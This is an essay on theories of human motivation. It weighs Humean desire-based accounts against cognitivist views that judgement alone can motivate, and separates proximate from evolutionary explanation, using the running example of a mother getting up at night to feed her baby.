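# Emotion, cognition and evolution in human motivation

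## Two questions about why people act

Motivation is whatever starts, directs and sustains an action. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists all study it, and their work addresses two questions. The first is what kind of mental state moves a person to act. The usual candidates are a feeling, a desire, and a judgement that the action is worth doing. The second is what evolution implies about people's goals. Natural selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human mind, but people disagree about what this implies for the goals people have.

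Answering one of these questions helps only a little in answering the other. A psychologist might find out exactly how fear makes people run without knowing why humans have fear at all. A biologist might show that ancestors who looked after their young left more descendants, but still not know whether affection, worry or habit led them to do so.

A baby starts to cry at three in the morning. The mother, who has slept for two hours, lies still for a moment, hoping the noise will stop, then gets up, warms a bottle and feeds the baby. Several explanations of why she did this sound right: she loves the baby; she thought it was hungry; she could not bear the crying; ancestors who ignored crying babies left fewer descendants. The first three describe her state of mind, and people who study motivation disagree about which of them identifies what moved her to act. The fourth describes evolutionary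 history rather than anyone's state of mind.

Both questions about motivation are requests for an explanation. Whether she ought to have got up is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a man, Galahad, who is pursuing a pointless scheme. His false beliefs and crazy desires explain what he does but do not justify it.

### What the words mean

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, give a common psychological definition of motivation as what energizes behaviour, by getting an action started, and directs it towards one thing rather than another. They criticize how psychologists use the idea to explain behaviour, such as when they attribute both monkeys working at puzzles and people learning for years to a "need for competence". The label helps researchers predict similar behaviour,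 but it leaves the mechanism unexplained. Saying that a mother got up for her crying baby because she has a maternal motive would be the same kind of explanation. It may be true, but it doesn't explain what happens between the baby's cry and the mother getting up.

A desire is a state that disposes whoever has it to bring something about, whether or not they feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a similar view as the most widely held theory, on which desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The mother wants the baby to eat, so she warms the bottle on the counter. If the bottle weren't there, she would look in the cupboard, and if the cupboard were empty, she would wake her partner. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to things seeming good, to attention or to a kind of learning from reward.

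A desire can be active even when a person does not act on it. As the mother walks down the hall, her desire to stay in bed still makes her think longingly of the pillow. She can also want the baby to eat both as an end in itself and as a means, because she will not sleep until it does. A very sleepy parent is slower to act for a child than a rested parent, but does not seem to want the child's welfare any less. This is a puzzle for any theory that measures the strength of a desire by its pull on action.

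Philosophers usually distinguish desire from belief by direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire moves a person to change the world to match it. Sobel and Copp (2001) quote the standard illustration, Elizabeth Anscombe's, in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man shops from a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Michael Smith tried to replace this picture with a description of how the two states behave. Suppose the mother believes that the baby had its milk at midnight, and then sees the midnight bottle full on the counter. Her belief tends to vanish, but her desire that the baby have its milk remains and leads her to warm the bottle.

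Sobel and Copp doubt that this can serve as a definition. An appearance changes a belief only when the person trusts the appearance. An experienced driver who seems to see puddles on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. To repair the account, Smith would have to add that the person believes what she seems to see, which would make the definition of belief circular. Some desires don't fit the account either. A fair-weather fan really wants her team to win, but stops wanting it once the team starts to lose. These objections look strong against direction of fit as an analysis of what beliefs and desires are, but direction of fit can still serve as a rough label for a difference that is clear in ordinary cases.

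Affect is anything that feels good or bad, from a mild liking to a full emotion. An emotion is an episode, such as fear or anger, that combines an evaluation of a situation, bodily change, readiness to act and usually a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She takes the bear to be dangerous, her heart speeds up, she feels awful, her jaw drops, she is ready to run and her attention fixes on the animal. Theorists broadly agree that these parts occur together in typical cases, but they have never agreed on which part makes the episode an emotion. Some choose the feeling, some the evaluation and some the motive to act. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the question, since people consider fear a better example of an emotion than awe and disagree about whether boredom is one. The mother has an emotion if she wakes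 in alarm, but perhaps only unpleasant affect if the crying merely grates on her.

Cognition means forming, storing and reasoning with representations of how things are. The mother recognises the cry, remembers the last feed and works out that the baby must be hungry. Many psychologists use the word for any processing of information, which would include desires and emotions, so a dispute over whether motivation is "cognitive" can turn out to be about what the word means. Even in the narrow sense, cognition is hard to separate from emotion. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, one person who loses a job responds with anger and another with joy, depending on how each sees the event.

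An action is goal-directed when a person chooses it because she expects a certain outcome and values that outcome at the time. Most of what the mother does at night is goal-directed. But suppose a car alarm wakes her while the baby is staying with its grandparents, and she is halfway to the nursery before she remembers that the baby is away. She walks there out of habit, since the walk won't lead to anything she wants. On any other night, the same walk would have looked exactly like a goal-directed action.

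### Three meanings of "motivation is emotional"

A person who says that motivation is emotional could mean any of these:

- the felt-emotion claim: every action needs a felt emotion;
- the valuation claim: every action needs some positive or negative valuation, felt or not;
- the desire claim: every action needs a desire.

The desire claim is the core of the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume. Sinhababu, a philosopher who defends the theory, holds that the only mental states necessary for action are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, so emotion is not required.

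So the desire claim can be true and the felt-emotion claim false if, as Smith thinks, a desire need not feel like anything. On his view, as described in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Holton, 2009), hunger and a few other desires may require a feeling, but desires in general are dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. On her fortieth bad night, the mother might feel no tenderness or alarm, only heaviness in her legs, and still fetch the bottle, test the milk on her wrist and go back for the bib. Her actions would be evidence that she wants the baby to eat, but not of an emotion.

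Holton worries about this because people hesitate to speak of desire when feeling is missing altogether. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who compulsively turns on every radio he can find but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. It is unclear whether the man wants the radios on. Perhaps desiring something has to involve pleasure in getting it or in looking forward to it.

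Even if it does, the felt-emotion claim does not follow. Brief pleasure at the thought of a quiet baby is affect, but it falls well short of an emotion. On a simple pleasure-based theory, the mother can act without feeling even that, because the theory requires only that she be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to her that the baby has eaten. To reach the felt-emotion claim, one would have to make the substantial further assumptions that a desire at work is always part of conscious experience, which some philosophers believe, and that this experience amounts to an emotion.

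The valuation claim can also be true without the felt-emotion claim. *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on a philosophy blog, says that desires represent how good or bad the options are for the creature, and that they are inputs to a computation of expected value that produces an intention. (The essay also rejects the usual direction of fit for desires. It holds that desires can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can, and that intentions work to change the world.) Such a computation could in principle use values that the person does not feel. Whether people ever choose this way is a question for experiments.

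Valuation and desire are also distinct. If a calm judgement that the baby needs milk, and that this is worth getting up for, can move the mother without any desire, then a valuation alone can motivate her and the desire claim is false. If a desire is only a disposition to act, then the man with the radios has desires without valuing what he does, and the valuation claim is false. The desire claim also leaves open where desires come from. The online index PhilPapers describes rationalists who accept that every intentional action needs a desire, but who think that a belief, such as the belief that one is obliged to give $200 to Oxfam, can produce the desire directly.

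A broad enough definition of "desire" or "valuing" would make either claim true. Holton points out that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action has one. The desire claim is worth arguing about only if desires have features of their own, which an intention or a moral judgement might lack. Similarly, someone who treats the mere fact that the mother got up as proof that she valued getting up has made the valuation claim true by definition, so no experiment can test it.

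### What selection explains

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in some trait, their offspring tend to inherit the difference, and individuals with one version leave more descendants than those with another. Over many generations the more successful version spreads. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors leave more descendants. Because relatives carry copies of many of the same genes, biologists use inclusive fitness, which is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of relatives. A childless aunt who keeps her sister's baby alive adds to her own inclusive fitness.

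An ultimate explanation is an account of why selection favoured a trait, while a proximate explanation is an account of how the mechanism works now. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, argue that understanding behaviour properly requires both. Kurzban (2011), in *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?*, illustrates the difference with the fact that people cannot hold their breath until they die. The proximate explanation involves carbon dioxide building up in the body, the ultimate explanation involves the oxygen a body needs to survive, and the two do not compete.

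Each kind of question divides in two. In *Why Do We Do What We Do?*, Mace (2024) lists mechanism and development as proximate questions, and evolutionary history and function as ultimate ones. The night feed raises all four. Mechanism covers what the cry does in the mother's brain and what she then feels, wants and thinks. Development is how she came to respond that way during her own life. Evolutionary history is how parental care arose in the line that led to humans, and function is what care did for the ancestors who gave it.

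The statements "she feeds the baby because she loves it" and "she feeds the baby because such love left more descendants" are compatible. Her love is a cause of what she does that night, and the descendants are the reason humans can feel such love. The evolutionary explanation depends on the other one, because selection can favour love for its effect on feeding only if love makes parents feed their babies. The first explanation competes with other proximate explanations, such as that she only wanted the noise to stop, and the second with other ultimate explanations, such as that love of babies is a by-product of a more general fondness that selection favoured for other reasons.

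People still mix up the two levels. Kurzban read on a website that dogs eat grass either because they like the texture or because they need roughage. Both could be true, and the need for roughage could be why they like the texture. He suspects that people stop looking once they have one explanation. Researchers make a related mistake when they answer an ultimate question with a proximate mechanism. For example, some have said that humans evolved to punish people who break norms because punishing is satisfying. This is like saying that people love babies because loving them is pleasant, which doesn't explain why it is pleasant.

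Daniel Nettle, who studies behaviour from an evolutionary standpoint, writes in *Hanging on to the Edges* that a proximate explanation "only kicks the can one pace down the road". That is fair, but an ultimate explanation alone leaves just as much unexplained. Some biologists also object to separating the two so sharply, arguing that the way organisms develop can affect how they evolve, and Mace calls the distinction a useful heuristic that studies of human behaviour sometimes blur. The objection is a good reason to include facts about development in evolutionary explanations, but it does not make love and descendants competing explanations.

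A more tempting error is to treat the ultimate explanation as a hidden motive, as if a mother's love concealed a desire for descendants. Whether anyone pursues reproduction as such is a question about minds, and the history of the trait does not answer it. An adoptive mother also gets up at three in the morning to feed her baby. This is consistent with the evolutionary explanation, which concerns what such love did among ancestors, not what it will do for her. Selection could also have produced night feeds through love, a dislike of crying, habit, or a judgement that babies need milk. We cannot infer which of these motivates her from the fact that feeding babies helped ancestors leave descendants.

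## The view that every action needs a desire

Many philosophers think that a desire was part of what got the mother out of bed. They usually start from an argument Hume made in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume used "passion" for desires and aversions as well as for states like anger and fear. He argued that reason can't move anyone to act without a passion and can't hold a passion back.

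### Hume's argument

1. Reason finds out what is true. It works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it learns from experience what causes what.
2. Arithmetic alone moves nobody. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt.
3. Knowing what causes what moves nobody either, unless the person cares about the cause or the effect. The prospect of pleasure or pain gives us an inclination or an aversion, and reasoning then directs it towards the means.
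4. So reason alone cannot produce an action.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion. Reason has no impulse of its own to supply, so it cannot hold back a passion.

Step 5 leads to Hume's famous claim that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thinks that what people call a conflict between reason and passion is really a conflict between two passions.

The argument that every action needs a desire is persuasive about ordinary factual knowledge. A burglar could know as well as the mother does that milk will settle a hungry baby, and still not feed the baby.

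Step 3 is the most questionable, because reason may discover not only causes and effects but also that some outcomes are worth caring about. Caring about the baby could then itself be a result of reasoning, and step 4 would not follow. Hume answers that reason deals only with truth and falsehood, and a passion can't be true or false because it doesn't represent anything. He says his anger no more refers to an object than his being over five feet tall does. He can therefore hold that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger isn't contrary to reason.

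Hume accepts that people call a passion unreasonable in two cases: when it rests on a false belief about what exists, and when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. In both cases he puts the fault in the belief. For example, someone who wants a fruit because they think it tastes excellent will stop wanting it once they are convinced that it doesn't.

The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept, though. The mother's desire is about the baby and the milk, and if it were about nothing, it could not make her go to the kitchen rather than the garage. A defender of Hume's conclusion needs a better account of how a desire differs from a belief.

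### Calm passions

Hume allows for desires that we barely feel, although step 3 sounds like the claim that every action needs a felt emotion, because it describes the inclination or aversion as an "emotion" that we feel. A few paragraphs later he writes that some desires, the calm passions, "produce little emotion in the mind", and that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. His examples include benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, along with a general appetite for what is good.

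Hume uses calm passions to explain what looks like the best evidence against his view, which is that people often act coolly against a strong feeling and it seems to them that reason has won. He argues that reasoning and calm passions both disturb the mind so little that people mistake one for the other. He holds that what we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones, and he repeated the point in his later *Dissertation on the Passions*.

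A calm passion can be a strong one. In the next section of the *Treatise*, *Of the causes of the violent passions*, Hume says that once a passion has become a settled principle of action, it usually directs what a person does without any agitation. Whether a passion is calm or violent depends a good deal on circumstances, and the same good can cause a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is far off. Although Hume advises anyone who wants to push someone into doing something to work on that person's violent passions, he denies that passions influence the will in proportion to their violence.

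Hume's account therefore offers weak support for the felt-emotion claim. If a barely noticeable passion can override a violent one, the amount of feeling doesn't explain the outcome, even though "little emotion" is still some emotion.

Hume himself may not have held the theory that bears his name. Sandis (2009) points out in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* that Hume classed belief as a kind of feeling and thought it influenced the passions. On this reading, the only beliefs that cannot produce action by themselves are those that come from reason alone. Moral beliefs can produce action because they come partly from sentiment. Sandis adds that Hume thought anything could in principle cause anything, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no belief could ever cause an action. If this is right, modern Humeans have less claim to Hume's authority than they suppose, but their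 theory could still be true.

### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Michael Smith offered Humeans a better account of the difference between belief and desire in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). The view was already close to orthodoxy. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, notes that Smith himself calls it a "dogma". The heart of Smith's defence is direction of fit, and Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, gives the argument briefly:

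1. To have a motive is to be in a state that amounts to having a goal.
2. The world should fit a goal.
3. A belief should fit the world.
4. So no belief can amount to having a goal.
5. Desires are the only states that the world should fit.
6. So every motive includes a desire.

Following Donald Davidson, Smith holds that a person's motivating reason for doing something consists of both a desire for some outcome and a belief that doing it would bring that outcome about. His view does not require Hume's odd claim that passions represent nothing. The mother's desire represents the baby as fed, just as a belief might, but when the baby is hungry, the baby's state has to change to match the desire.

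Smith's conclusion is weaker than it first looks, because he does not deny that beliefs can produce desires. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match will be off if it rains, will come to believe that the match is off. The first two beliefs explain the third, but it would be strange to call them motives for holding it. Smith thinks a belief might likewise explain why a rational person acquires a desire without being a motive for it. This is his reply to Thomas Nagel, who held that some desires are themselves motivated with no further desire behind them. Smith's theory therefore allows that the mother's judgement that she ought to feed the baby could alone make her want to, and a rationalist could agree with nearly all of the theory.

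The argument depends mostly on step 5, and in 1988 Smith claimed only that this step seemed plausible in the light of his earlier article. Steps 2 and 3 also help less than they appear to, because they concern what ought to fit what, whereas a theory of motivation has to explain what makes people act. A shopper's trolley should match his list even if he has left the list at home, where it has no effect on what he buys. Smith can answer that having a goal involves being disposed to pursue it, but that returns him to the description of how desires behave that Sobel and Copp attacked with their example of the fair-weather fan. The steps also don't show that a single state couldn't have both directions of fit. Someone's judgement that the baby needs feeding, for example, might be answerable to the facts and also set her a goal. Philip Pettit replied in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*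 (1987) that Smith's earlier article clarified the debate but did not settle it in the Humeans' favour.

### Is the theory trivial?

Holton's warning about broad definitions applies to step 5. If "desire" means any state that the world should fit, the step is true by definition, and no discovery about the mind could count against it.

In the essay *Moral Motivation*, Michael Huemer argues that this view is trivial if "desire" covers everything that leads to intentional action, and obviously false if the word has its ordinary meaning. His reason for the second claim is that people sometimes want to do something, judge that it would be unjust or dishonourable, and hold back because of that judgement. G. F. Schueler's *Desire* (1995) develops a related complaint, that Humeans switch between the broad meaning, which makes their theory look undeniable, and the narrow one, which makes it look interesting.

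The narrow version is not obviously false. The mother might well say that she doesn't want to get up but has to. In everyday speech, though, "want" often refers to what a person would enjoy, and she would enjoy sleeping. She could still be strongly averse to leaving the baby hungry, and an aversion is a desire that something not happen. We can't tell from what she says whether she has that aversion.

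The other half of the dilemma is harder to escape. To make the theory worth arguing about, a Humean has to name some mark of desire that we could look for apart from the action it explains. Smith's *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) goes some way towards this by treating a desire for something for its own sake as made up of dispositions to feel as well as dispositions to act. Someone who is disposed to be pleased when she imagines an outcome should also, if she is coherent, be disposed to bring it about. But people can fall short of this standard of rationality, so we can't use it to predict what a particular tired person will feel.

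### Sinhababu's two theses

Neil Sinhababu thinks that Smith's theory says too little about desire and lets reasoning do too much. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), he proposes two theses instead. The first, mentioned earlier, is that action requires a desire and at most one other thing, a belief about means. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if one of its premises is a desire.

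Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, makes both theses stronger:

- A person has some motivation to do something if and only if she has a desire for an outcome, combined with a belief that doing it would make the outcome more likely.
- Reasoning creates a new desire if and only if it combines an existing desire for an outcome with a belief that the newly desired thing would make that outcome more likely. Reasoning removes a desire only by breaking up such a combination.

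The first of these makes a desire and a means-end belief together necessary and sufficient for motivation. They are not sufficient for action, since a stronger desire can lead the person to act differently. The mother wants to sleep and believes that staying in bed would help, so she has some motivation to stay there even as she gets up.

The versions differ slightly. The 2009 wording allows for action on a desire alone, while the later wording requires a belief every time. In his doctoral dissertation, *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) considers a man who just wants to move his hand and does so. He asks whether the man must also believe that by moving his hand he will move his hand. Sinhababu sees nothing in the experience of acting that gives us a reason to think this belief plays any part, and he leaves the question open.

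The real disagreement between Sinhababu and Smith is over the second thesis. Both are trying to solve a puzzle about morality that comes from three claims many people find attractive: moral judgements are beliefs, moral judgements can motivate people by themselves, and no belief can motivate anyone by itself. If all three were true, nobody could ever make a moral judgement. Smith's solution is that the belief that an action is right can generate a new desire through reasoning. Sinhababu's second thesis rules this out, and he accuses Smith of betraying Hume to the Kantians. He instead rejects the claim that moral judgements can motivate people by themselves. On his view, the mother's belief that she ought to feed the baby can lead her to act only with the help of a desire she already has, perhaps a desire not to do wrong.

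Some Humeans hold that all this follows from the concept of action. Sinhababu claims only that it is true of human beings, and he allows that other possible creatures might work differently. His narrower claim is useful because evidence about human psychology can count against it.

### What else a desire does

His defence against the charge of triviality is that a desire has several effects besides action:

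- **Pleasure and displeasure.** A person feels pleasure when the thing she wants comes to seem more likely, or when she imagines it vividly, and displeasure when it comes to seem less likely.
- **Attention.** She notices things she associates with what she wants. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie and not the hum of the refrigerator.
- **Vividness.** A vivid sight or thought of the thing makes the desire stronger. It increases the feelings a great deal and the motivation somewhat less.

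Desires also divide into positive desires and aversions. Someone with a positive desire, such as for a delicious meal, feels delight if she gets what she wants and disappointment if she doesn't. Someone with an aversion, such as to missing a flight, feels relief if she avoids it and anxiety at the prospect that she won't.

By Sinhababu's rough rule, the amount of pleasure is proportional to the strength of the desire multiplied by the increase in probability, or by the vividness of the image. Suppose the mother thinks there is an even chance that any milk is left, and then finds a full carton. Her confidence rises by 50 percentage points, so the discovery should please her about five times as much as if she had been 90 per cent sure beforehand. If she had been certain, it should hardly please her at all.

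If a desire is only a disposition to act, as on the thin account, we can use it to predict only what a person will do. On the richer account, we can also predict what she will enjoy hearing, what she will dread and what she will notice, and we should expect these things to go together. If people regularly pursued goals but felt nothing about success or failure, even when they pictured both vividly, the richer account would be wrong and the thin one would be unaffected.

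Sinhababu's most detailed case concerns obligation, which critics have long thought feels nothing like desire. A teacher has promised to return his students' papers in the morning, and friends invite him to a party. He stays in and grades, saying that he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. If he is tempted to go, the thought of the party excites him and the thought of missing it disappoints him, while the thought of facing his students without their papers makes him anxious. Because anxiety goes with aversion, Sinhababu concludes that the teacher is acting on an aversion to breaking his promise, and that obligation feels different from excitement about a party because the two involve different kinds of desire. He argues that everyone already needs aversions to explain why a man surrounded by bees moves away, so the Humean is not introducing a new kind of mental state.

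A steadier teacher never considers going to the party. He feels less strongly about the grading than about the party, but he grades anyway. Sinhababu argues that obligation is too abstract to picture and that a reliable person seldom imagines letting people down, so nothing makes his aversion to doing so violent. It should become violent if he pictures the students' disappointed faces. Sinhababu is describing Hume's calm passion, but he also specifies what would stir it up.

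Sinhababu uses similar reasoning on a case of Stephen Darwall's. Roberta learns about other people's suffering, is shocked and dismayed, and forms a desire to help, apparently from her new beliefs alone. Sinhababu takes her dismay as a sign that she was averse to suffering all along. But learning about the suffering could equally have caused both the dismay and the desire, without any earlier aversion. He replies that giving beliefs the power to please, distress and direct attention makes a theory more complicated, because it copies all the properties of desire into belief.

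That argument is reasonable but not decisive. Beliefs about what matters may work differently from beliefs about bus times, and if they do, a simpler theory that leaves out the difference would be wrong. The evidence is also rather informal. Sinhababu cites Timothy Schroeder's work on how the brain produces the motivational and pleasurable effects of desire, but he relies mostly on imagined examples that readers must compare with their own experience.

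### The parent who feels only tired

A mother on her fortieth bad night with her baby feels only tiredness, but she still gets up to warm the milk. For Smith, her disposition to get the baby fed counts as a desire, even if she doesn't notice it. He holds that a desire usually stays in the background while the person attends to the facts that make it relevant, so the mother is thinking about the hungry baby and the cold bottle.

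Sinhababu can also allow for motivation without feeling. In his own example, he gets dressed in the morning because he is averse to being naked in public, but he feels no dread as he puts on his shirt, because he isn't picturing himself naked in public and there is no real chance of it. The mother has fed the baby on thirty-nine nights and doesn't doubt that she will do it again.

But he has to predict more about her feelings than Smith does. If she opens the cupboard and finds no milk, she should feel sudden displeasure, and if she then finds a carton behind the cereal, she should feel better. Whether she feels relief or delight would indicate which kind of desire she has. Her reactions could even show what she wants. Suppose the baby goes quiet before she reaches it. If she only wanted the noise to stop, she should be relieved and go back to bed, but if she wanted the baby to eat, she should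 still be uneasy.

The crying is a difficulty for Sinhababu, however. Nothing in his bedroom reminds him of being naked in public, but the mother can hear a hungry baby through the wall, and on his account such a vivid reminder should make her feel something. Perhaps it does, and she can't tell the unpleasantness of the crying from the unpleasantness of being awake. Or perhaps after forty nights the sound no longer brings a hungry baby vividly to mind. Either could be true, but a Humean who offers such explanations only after the feeling fails to appear makes the theory untestable again.

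The empty cupboard is a better test because Sinhababu can predict what should happen. Suppose there is no milk in the house, and the mother pictures the baby crying with hunger until morning but isn't troubled at all. She still walks to the all-night shop because she judges that she should. Sinhababu would struggle to find a desire in her, while on the thin account the walk itself would be enough to prove that she had one.

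## The view that judgement alone can move people

Motivational cognitivists hold that some beliefs and judgements can move a person without an earlier desire. An example is a mother who walks to the all-night shop because she judges that she should, and who isn't troubled by the thought of a hungry baby. In his essay *Moral Motivation*, Huemer imagines someone at a station who believes that the airport train is about to leave. On its own, that belief gives him no reason to board or to stay put, because that depends on whether he wants to get to the airport. The belief that it would be good to go to the airport is different, because it picks out something to do. Huemer thinks the Humean theory looks plausible mainly because people test it on beliefs like the one about the train.

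He is right about the difference, but a person can pick out a goal without pursuing it. The traveller could agree that it would be good to go, yet stay on his bench. A cognitivist has to explain what would make him get up.

Tanyi (2013), in *Pure Cognitivism and Beyond*, separates three Humean claims about desire that a cognitivist could deny: a desire provides the motivation for an action, it is a real state of mind and not just a way of describing someone who acts, and it is distinct from any belief, so that a person could have one without the other. Jonathan Dancy denies that the desire provides the motivation, Thomas Nagel denies that it always has to be a real state of mind, and John McDowell denies that it has to be distinct from the belief.

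### Nagel on prudence

A man who isn't hungry buys food today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*, thinks reason requires this sort of foresight, because the present is only one time among others and tomorrow's hunger will be as real as hunger now. He argues for altruism in the same way, saying that each of us is only one person among others, so someone else's pain gives us a reason to act whether or not we feel sympathy.

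Nagel accepts that the shopper wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow. But he distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as thirst, which simply come over us, from motivated desires, which we reach by deliberating. His argument that a motivated desire needn't have another desire behind it goes roughly like this:

1. If the thought of his future happiness moves someone to act, then it is correct to say that he wants his future happiness.
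2. This follows just from the fact that the thought moved him.
3. So the desire is a logically necessary condition of his being moved, but it needn't be one of the causes.

Pigden replies with a parallel in *A Niggle at Nagel*. If John is a son, it follows from the meaning of the word that he has or had parents, but they still played a part in producing him. Similarly, our description of the shopper could imply that he has a desire, and that desire could still have caused him to go to the shop.

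This reply seems correct. Nagel's argument works only against a Humean who tries to prove that desires cause actions from the fact that we always describe people as wanting what they pursue. Pigden also asked students in New Zealand and England about Alice, who flips a switch believing that it will turn on the light. About 89 per cent of the New Zealand students and 72 per cent of the English students said that a desire for light caused her to do it. Their answers are evidence of what people mean by "desire", which is all Pigden wanted, but they don't show what goes on in Alice.

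Nagel could still be right about where motivated desires come from. Finding a desire just before an action isn't enough to show that he is wrong, because Smith already allows that a belief can produce a desire. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, says the crucial question for further evidence is whether the desire must always come before the normative belief, the belief about what one should do. In the case of a mother who feeds her baby, the question is whether she wanted the baby fed before she judged that she ought to feed it.

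The shopper is a poor test of whether judgement alone can move people, since he has presumably always disliked being hungry. A better example for Nagel would be a twenty-year-old who has never thought about old age, reads a table of figures and starts a pension. A Humean can reply that she had always wanted to avoid being poor at any age. That may be true, but we would want evidence for it other than the pension.

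### McDowell on seeing a situation rightly

McDowell endorses Nagel's argument and adds that the virtuous person has a particular way of seeing a situation, instead of an extra desire. He holds that nobody can see it that way without seeing a reason to act. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) defends his further idea that moral requirements "silence" other considerations. A mother who saw the hungry baby as a virtuous person does wouldn't weigh its hunger against her sleep. She would know she was tired, but her tiredness wouldn't count as a reason to stay in bed.

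One objection is that people often believe they should help but don't. Margaret Little, who develops McDowell's view, replies that people are guaranteed to be motivated only while they see the situation as one where helping is right, and that they can stop seeing it that way but keep the belief. Tanyi describes her comparison with a pointillist painting. A viewer who has seen the dots as Marilyn Monroe's face can stop seeing the face and still believe that the dots can be seen that way.

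Little needs to explain what this seeing consists of, apart from the fact that it motivates. She says it belongs to a broad practical conception of how to live, and to a skill that nobody can have without a practical orientation. A Humean will suspect that this orientation is really a desire. Tanyi thinks Little's explanation lacks detail, and suggests that emotion could supply it. Someone can judge that a gorilla is dangerous without feeling afraid, or can see it as dangerous in a way that includes the fear. If McDowell's virtuous person sees things in this second way, however, judgement alone doesn't move her.

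### Dancy's pure cognitivism

Dancy thinks that Nagel and McDowell concede too much to the Humeans, because they still allow some desires to do some of the work. On his pure cognitivism, beliefs do all the motivating. Tanyi reconstructs the argument in more steps than these, but the central ones are:

1. What motivates a person is different from her state of being motivated, since the one explains the other.
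2. Nobody desires anything without being motivated to some degree.
3. So to desire something is to be motivated.
4. So what motivates her must be something other than a desire, and the only other candidate is a belief.

On this view, a mother's belief that her baby is hungry explains why she wants to feed it. This fits how people talk about most of their desires. For example, someone who wants to change jobs can usually say what is good about the new job.

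Tanyi attacks step 2 with an example of Daniel Friedrich's. Harry wants Paula to fall in love with him without his doing anything to bring it about. He won't buy her flowers, because if the flowers worked he wouldn't have got what he wanted. He has a desire, but nothing he could do would help satisfy it. Dancy considers other desires that we can't act on, such as wanting the past to have been different, and says our frustration shows that we are motivated but have no way to act. But Harry needn't be frustrated, since he imposed the restriction on himself. If Harry counts as motivated because he would act if he came to believe that some action would work, then by the same standard, as Tony Milligan points out, Gandhi was motivated to commit murder, since he might have killed people if he had come to believe that killing them was desirable.

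Step 3 also doesn't follow from step 2. Lightning causes the thunder that always comes with it, but the two aren't the same thing. Desire might similarly cause the motivation that always comes with it, as Humeans believe.

These objections defeat Dancy's argument. They don't show that beliefs never motivate, because Harry does nothing, so there is no action to explain.

Dancy's considered view is odder, since he thinks the mother is moved by the fact that the baby is hungry, not by any state of her mind. Darwall (2003) argues in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes* that this disagreement with Humeans is partly verbal. Dancy uses "motivating reason" to mean the consideration in the light of which someone acts, while Smith uses it to mean the state of mind that explains the action. The mother can truthfully say that she got up because the baby was hungry without settling what state of mind she was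 in. But Darwall thinks Dancy draws attention to a difference Humeans neglect, between having a goal and taking something as a reason. Quinn's man who turns on every radio arguably has a goal, but he sees no reason to pursue it.

### Besires

A besire is a single state that has both a belief's and a desire's direction of fit. If moral judgements are besires, then anyone who makes one is already motivated.

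Park (2013), in *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment*, distinguishes two versions of the besire theory. In the simple version, the belief and the desire have the same content, so judging that it is right to save a drowning child would involve wanting it to be right, which is a peculiar thing to want. In the better version, a person believes that saving the child is right and wants to act accordingly, by saving the child, praising someone else who does, or condemning a good swimmer who stands and watches. One state can then have both directions of fit without contradiction, because they apply to different contents.

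Smith's point that beliefs and desires respond differently to evidence doesn't refute the better version either. If a thirsty man opens the fridge and finds no water, he loses both his belief that there is water in it and his desire to act as if there were.

Park prefers a different objection. If the man drinks from a bottle on the table before he gets to the fridge, he still believes that there is water in the fridge but no longer wants to act on that belief. So the belief and the desire are separate states. This is true of beliefs about water in a fridge, but few people ever thought that those were besires (single states that are both beliefs and desires). Park needs an example in which someone keeps a moral judgement but loses the motivation to act on it.

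Nick Zangwill comes closer to refuting this view with the example of two people who are equally sure that taking a bribe is wrong. One cares more about morality and refuses, and the other takes the money. Park replies on behalf of the besire theorist that a besire could have both a degree of confidence and a strength of motivation, and that only the second differs between these people. But if the motivation can vary independently of the confidence, it is hard to see why we should call this one state rather than a belief and a desire that often occur together.

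### The depressed and the amoral

A severely depressed mother hears her baby and is certain that she ought to feed it, but she doesn't move. She is a counterexample to the view that judging one ought to do something guarantees some motivation to do it, unless something is wrong with her judgement.

Sergio Tenenbaum says that a cognitivist has to hold that listless people haven't fully grasped the content of their moral beliefs. Park asks what they have instead, given that they sincerely report a belief. A listless mother can explain why babies need feeding at night, and she would correct anyone who denied it. The only sign that she has failed to grasp anything is that she stays in bed instead of feeding her baby, so Tenenbaum seems to be protecting cognitivism by defining a full grasp as one that motivates.

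According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, Russ Shafer-Landau holds that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but don't always do so, because exhaustion, serious depression or a strong contrary impulse can stop them. If a moral belief fails to move someone, that doesn't show that such beliefs can never motivate by themselves, just as a damp match that fails to light doesn't show that striking never lights matches.

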